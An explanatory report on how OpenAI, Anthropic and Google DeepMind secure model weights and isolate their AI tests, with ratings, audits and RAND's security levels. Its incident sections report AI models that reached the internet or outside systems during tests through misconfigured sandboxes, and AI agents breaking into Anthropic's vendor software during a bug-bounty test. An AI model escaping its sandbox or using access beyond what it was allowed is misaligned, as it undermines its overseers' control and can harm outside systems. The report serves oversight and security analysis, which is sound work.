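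Most of these hidden channels were slow and hard to use, though even a slow one could carry an encryption key. The tests also show that a shared physical machine, like the software mirror, can connect virtual machines that look separate. A company can avoid this by running its most sensitive work on dedicated physical machines, which costs more.

On 18 November, OpenAI summarized its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the statement. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. In July, OpenAI took more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, because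 the 35-second stop still requires a person to recognize a problem and give the order.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also proposed a broader rule requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

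The new boundary surrounds the workspace in which a model acts, and OpenAI's own infrastructure lies outside it. The machines that store and run the weights are separate from that workspace. They benefit if the research network has fewer routes out, but OpenAI's announcement that training takes place offline does not mean that they are air-gapped.

### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three intrusions by Claude models, which took place across six of the runs. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because Irregular, the outside company that ran it, had left it connected after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

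Anthropic was more explicit than OpenAI about what the models could reach. It ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and wrote that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of the incidents. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about the network that holds Anthropic's weights, but they show that the company had not checked whether a supposedly closed environment was closed, and that nobody was watching most of its tests in real time.

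Anthropic changed how it isolates its tests as a result. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built similar protection, and some of that training had not yet resumed. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but found several configuration errors that models had used.

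The changes that most affect weights had started earlier, in April, when Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security because its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which OpenAI had reported doing in its research environment in 2024. It also retired some shared internal services and required the rest to verify each other's identity. These steps address the weakness that OpenAI's models later found in OpenAI's software mirror. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

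Anthropic also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some therefore still had standing access nearly a year after Anthropic reported its two-party control. Anthropic did not say how many lost this access or how many kept it.

In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests at two partners, unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. Meta reported that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. These reports may overlap, because *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario.

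Google has not publicly reported a comparable incident or announced a change to its isolation in response to these events. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* predates all the disclosures. Google may have reviewed its own tests and found nothing, or made changes without announcing them.

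## How outsiders have assessed the claims

The companies wrote most of the accounts described so far, and OpenAI investigated its own breach. Outsiders who have tried to check these accounts had very different amounts of evidence. Some read only what the companies publish, while others interviewed employees or audited particular systems. Since autumn 2026, a few have worked inside the companies, and one startup broke into Anthropic's business software.

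### Ratings based on published documents

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the experts public documents, news reports and answers to a survey, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all completed. Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

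SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They found that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, about three times the median, which implies a median of roughly 18%. The table includes the scores SaferAI published for the three companies earlier in 2025. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so these scores may no longer be current.

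| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall (July 2026) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| SaferAI, safety framework (2025) | 35% | 33% | 20% |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for that grade.

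The experts thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, and credited the company with getting outside reviews of its risk reports. They criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override the group that advises them on safety. They praised Google DeepMind for basing its security levels on RAND's, but found it unclear who at the company could stop a release. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, gave a similar reason for Google's low score in 2025, saying the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

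None of these grades measures how well a company protects its weights. The institute writes that it cannot assess this because companies rarely disclose the information. Weight security comes up mainly under "risk treatment", one of four indicators in the area of safety frameworks, which also covers measures against misuse. If every indicator and area counted equally, risk treatment would make up 1/24 of the overall grade, about 4%.

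This kind of rating depends on what a company publishes. If two companies protected their weights identically, the one that described its controls would score higher. A company could also score well by publishing an excellent policy that it follows poorly. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

These ratings are more useful for tracking changes in promises, because both the old and new versions of a policy are public. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat on its framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also noted that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if competitors have weaker safeguards, and that Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

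The index was also soon out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the breach of OpenAI's research environment. Its comparison of safety frameworks used OpenAI's policy of April 2025, as OpenAI had published its governance framework only six days before evidence collection ended.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and identifies weight security as one of the elements they share. METR does not grade the policies, so the comparison is evidence that the companies agree on the need to protect weights, but not that they do it equally well.

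### Gladstone AI's interviews

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with company employees, who can describe weaknesses their employers would never publish. The report, by Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises the US government on AI risks, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated the leading AI companies and that other powers probably have too.

Gladstone AI's public evidence is indirect. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could have let an attacker steal weights. Someone had reported one of them on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the company left it unfixed for months. Gladstone AI withheld the technical details. OpenAI replied that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they seemed outdated and did not reflect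 its current security.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI had heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. An insider also told them about a security official at one company who was not worried about Chinese theft. These stories suggest that some staff took security lightly in 2024, but they don't show how the company stored its most valuable weights.

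Gladstone AI's claim is plausible. China has a strong motive and capable intelligence services, and AI companies employ thousands of people who use ordinary office software. But "penetrated" could mean that a spy recruited one employee in the sales department, read the company's email for a year, or copied a finished model. Isolating weights is meant to stop an intruder who has done either of the first two from copying a model. Gladstone AI's claim could therefore be true whether or not the isolation worked.

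American data centers depend on components made in China, and Gladstone AI's report also warns that China could compromise many of them for espionage or sabotage. Network isolation cannot solve this problem, because a tampered component inside an isolated segment is already past the segment's outer defenses. Limits on outgoing data could still make it harder to send weights out. One attack in the report, which would sabotage a data center rather than steal weights, would cost as little as $20,000 and could put a $2 billion facility out of action for six months to a year.

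### Audits and hired attackers

Companies can also pay outsiders to examine systems that the public never sees. Two common results of these examinations are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which business customers often ask for before they trust a supplier with their data.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, if the company says a manager approves each request for access, the auditor may check a sample of requests for those approvals.

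ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company has to identify its risks, choose controls for them and regularly review whether the controls work. The 2022 version lists 93 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why they do not apply.

OpenAI and Anthropic advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification for their commercial services, as Google does for its cloud. The company chooses the scope of both, so they may show that it handles customers' data carefully without covering the machines on which it trains new models. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was still exploring which standards to apply to its research environment, because protecting weights was an unusual problem that existing standards did not fully cover.

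An auditor also does not normally try to defeat the controls. A company could have a complete record of approvals even if a careless approver had accepted a thief's request. A company needs a penetration test, in which it hires people to try to break in, to get evidence of how its defenses hold up under attack. OpenAI said in 2024 that an outside consultancy had tested its research environment. In 2025, it announced that it had hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its office, cloud and production systems.

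Penetration tests are limited by time and money. Four testers who spend two weeks on a company's systems do eight person-weeks of work. In RAND's third class of attack, OC3, ten experienced professionals work for several months. Six months would give them 260 person-weeks, more than 30 times as much. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, has 650 times as much as the testers. A penetration test can give strong evidence of a problem by finding a way in, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the systems would withstand such groups.

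In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned several outside checks. Independent experts would review its threat assessment, auditors would test a sample of its controls, and skilled attackers would try to break in. Anthropic later reported that an audit of its early design for the ASL-3 standard had found important improvements to make, which is some evidence that the auditors were thorough. Anthropic did not publish the audit, so outsiders do not know what the auditors found or whether Anthropic fixed all of it before activating the standard.

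Most other results are also private. Companies normally give their SOC 2 reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company passed its audit but leaves out the auditor's detailed findings. Keeping a weakness secret makes sense until it is fixed, since a report on it would help thieves, but is harder to justify afterward. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute, Google's service for processing users' data, is public, so companies can publish at least some of this work. None of the three has published a comparable review of how it stores its most valuable weights.

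### METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI

An auditor usually sees what the company has selected. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR broader access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

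METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can remove confidential information from them. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether a finding depends on it. This prevents Anthropic from secretly removing the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, although readers still cannot examine that evidence.

The first report from this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company protected its weights. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

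A report on weight security would probably contain even more redactions, because the details would help thieves as well as competitors. It could still answer questions that Anthropic's own documents leave open. For instance, without revealing Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, METR could say whether they cover every connection from the machines that hold weights. It could also say whether the company has a complete list of its checkpoints.

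METR may not be the best organization for that work, because its staff specialize in measuring what AI models can do, and reviewing data centers and networks requires different skills. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

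In November, OpenAI made similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. All four are known mainly for studying how models behave or what happens inside them. This work may reveal whether a model would try to copy its own weights, but it is unlikely to establish whether a criminal group could steal them.

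Attackers can also target assessors who know a company's secrets. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and that they later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Its staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's equipment, which should help keep Anthropic's data off METR's machines.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

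In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. The two companies had no agreement on what Cathedral should examine. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting project, founded Cathedral.

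Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, human resources and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software or the flaws.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its business systems, including some that held contact details for customers and partners. It said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and disabled the software until the supplier had confirmed a fix. It has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

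Cathedral says its agents broke into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into software that Anthropic wrote itself, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post. Both statements can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route. The failed attempts offer little reassurance, because an attacker who found Anthropic's own software too difficult would also have moved on to its suppliers.

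In a draft report, Cathedral wrote that the intrusion revealed a serious gap between what attackers can now do and how well the most advanced American companies defend themselves. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some rules of the bounty program and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible.

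The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. Stamos thought the researchers had found a major problem. He said that outside software connected to a company's own systems is a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The intrusion is mildly encouraging evidence that Anthropic's weights are isolated. If the weights had been on the same network as the sales software, with no barrier between them, Anthropic could hardly have been confident that the intruders hadn't reached them. But the public accounts don't describe any attempt by Cathedral to get from the business systems to the weights. A thief who wanted the weights would have tried, and the stolen information could have helped. Slack messages can reveal which engineers work on a new model, and transcripts of their meetings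 can help a thief write a convincing request for access.

Anthropic's account of its monitoring is also incomplete. Anthropic says it detected "some" of the activity, so it may have missed the rest until Cathedral reported it. The agents had already read private messages when Anthropic cut them off. Cutting them off at that point is too late to protect a secret of a few pages, but it might stop the theft of a file of several terabytes.

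### RAND's measures and the companies' statements

None of these assessors has publicly checked a company's weight storage against RAND's lists, but the companies' own statements allow a rough comparison. The table below uses measures from RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL3 and SL4, and several steps that RAND urgently recommended to every leading developer. "In place" means the company has said so, and "proposed" includes measures that a policy lists as possible.

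| RAND's measure | Where RAND lists it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all copies of the weights in a few central systems | SL3 | In place for the models behind the July breach; otherwise not mentioned | Partly in place: restricts storage locations, number unknown | Proposed in 2024 |
| Run nothing less secure on machines that hold weights | SL3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proposed in 2024, as dedicated hardware |
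| Reduce the number of people who can open the weights | Urgent steps | In place, number unknown | In place, number unknown | Proposed in 2024 |
| Make it harder to extract weights through the tools that staff and customers use | Urgent steps | Partly in place: limits on staff queries | Considered a trial of API-only access, but did not choose it | Proposed in 2024 |
| Have outside experts simulate realistic attacks | Urgent steps | In place | Promised in 2025 | Proposed; does not specify outside experts |
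| Protect weights in use with confidential computing | Urgent steps; also advised for models that need SL4 | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed in 2024; in use for some users' data |
| Keep weights in isolated storage | SL4 | Proposed | Prototypes of isolated environments | Proposed |
| Limit outgoing data in hardware | SL4 | Not mentioned | Limit in place; hardware not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Treat details of the protection system as sensitive | SL4 | In place | In place | Not mentioned |

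The table covers only a sample of RAND's measures, and a company may have measures in place that are marked "not mentioned". Google DeepMind looks weakest partly because it publishes policies instead of descriptions of its systems.

The only SL4 measure that OpenAI and Anthropic clearly report is secrecy about their defenses. A company that follows this RAND recommendation will not publish enough for outsiders to confirm that it has followed the others.

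The evidence for SL3 is also incomplete. None of the three companies says that its machines holding weights exclude less secure software, and Anthropic comes closest to meeting the rule on central storage. A company that reached the goal of SL3 by other means would have to show how its defenses performed, and the companies rarely publish such evidence.

None of the three companies claims to meet SL3. OpenAI has not named a RAND level, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires less than SL3 despite the similar name. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2 security, as an earlier version of its framework recommended. The post notes that Google did not justify the claim but calls it "totally credible". That seems reasonable, because SL2 is meant to stop only a lone professional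 hacker, and Google has defended far larger systems against much stronger attackers for years.

### Which attackers the companies could stop

In the same post, one outsider guesses from public information that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and argues that Google's SL2 seems inadequate to prevent misuse of its current models.

Outside specialists are more confident that the companies could not stop a determined state. Researchers told Gladstone AI that security at the leading companies had improved somewhat in the year before its 2025 report but was still completely inadequate against attacks by nation states. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs had already stolen secrets from the chip company Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable.

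RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a national project to build advanced AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, would need SL5 only to protect itself from a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. None of the three companies has since claimed to have reached it, or committed unilaterally to stopping a leading state that targets its weights.

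The main disagreement is about RAND's third class of attackers, which includes organized criminals, industrial spies and employees with access. Anthropic says its weights are highly protected against the criminals and spies. Greenblatt doubted this in 2025 because criminals often work through a hacked employee's account, and Habryka doubted it because cloud companies' staff can reach the machines. Neither had seen Anthropic's systems, and no outsider who has seen them has published an answer.
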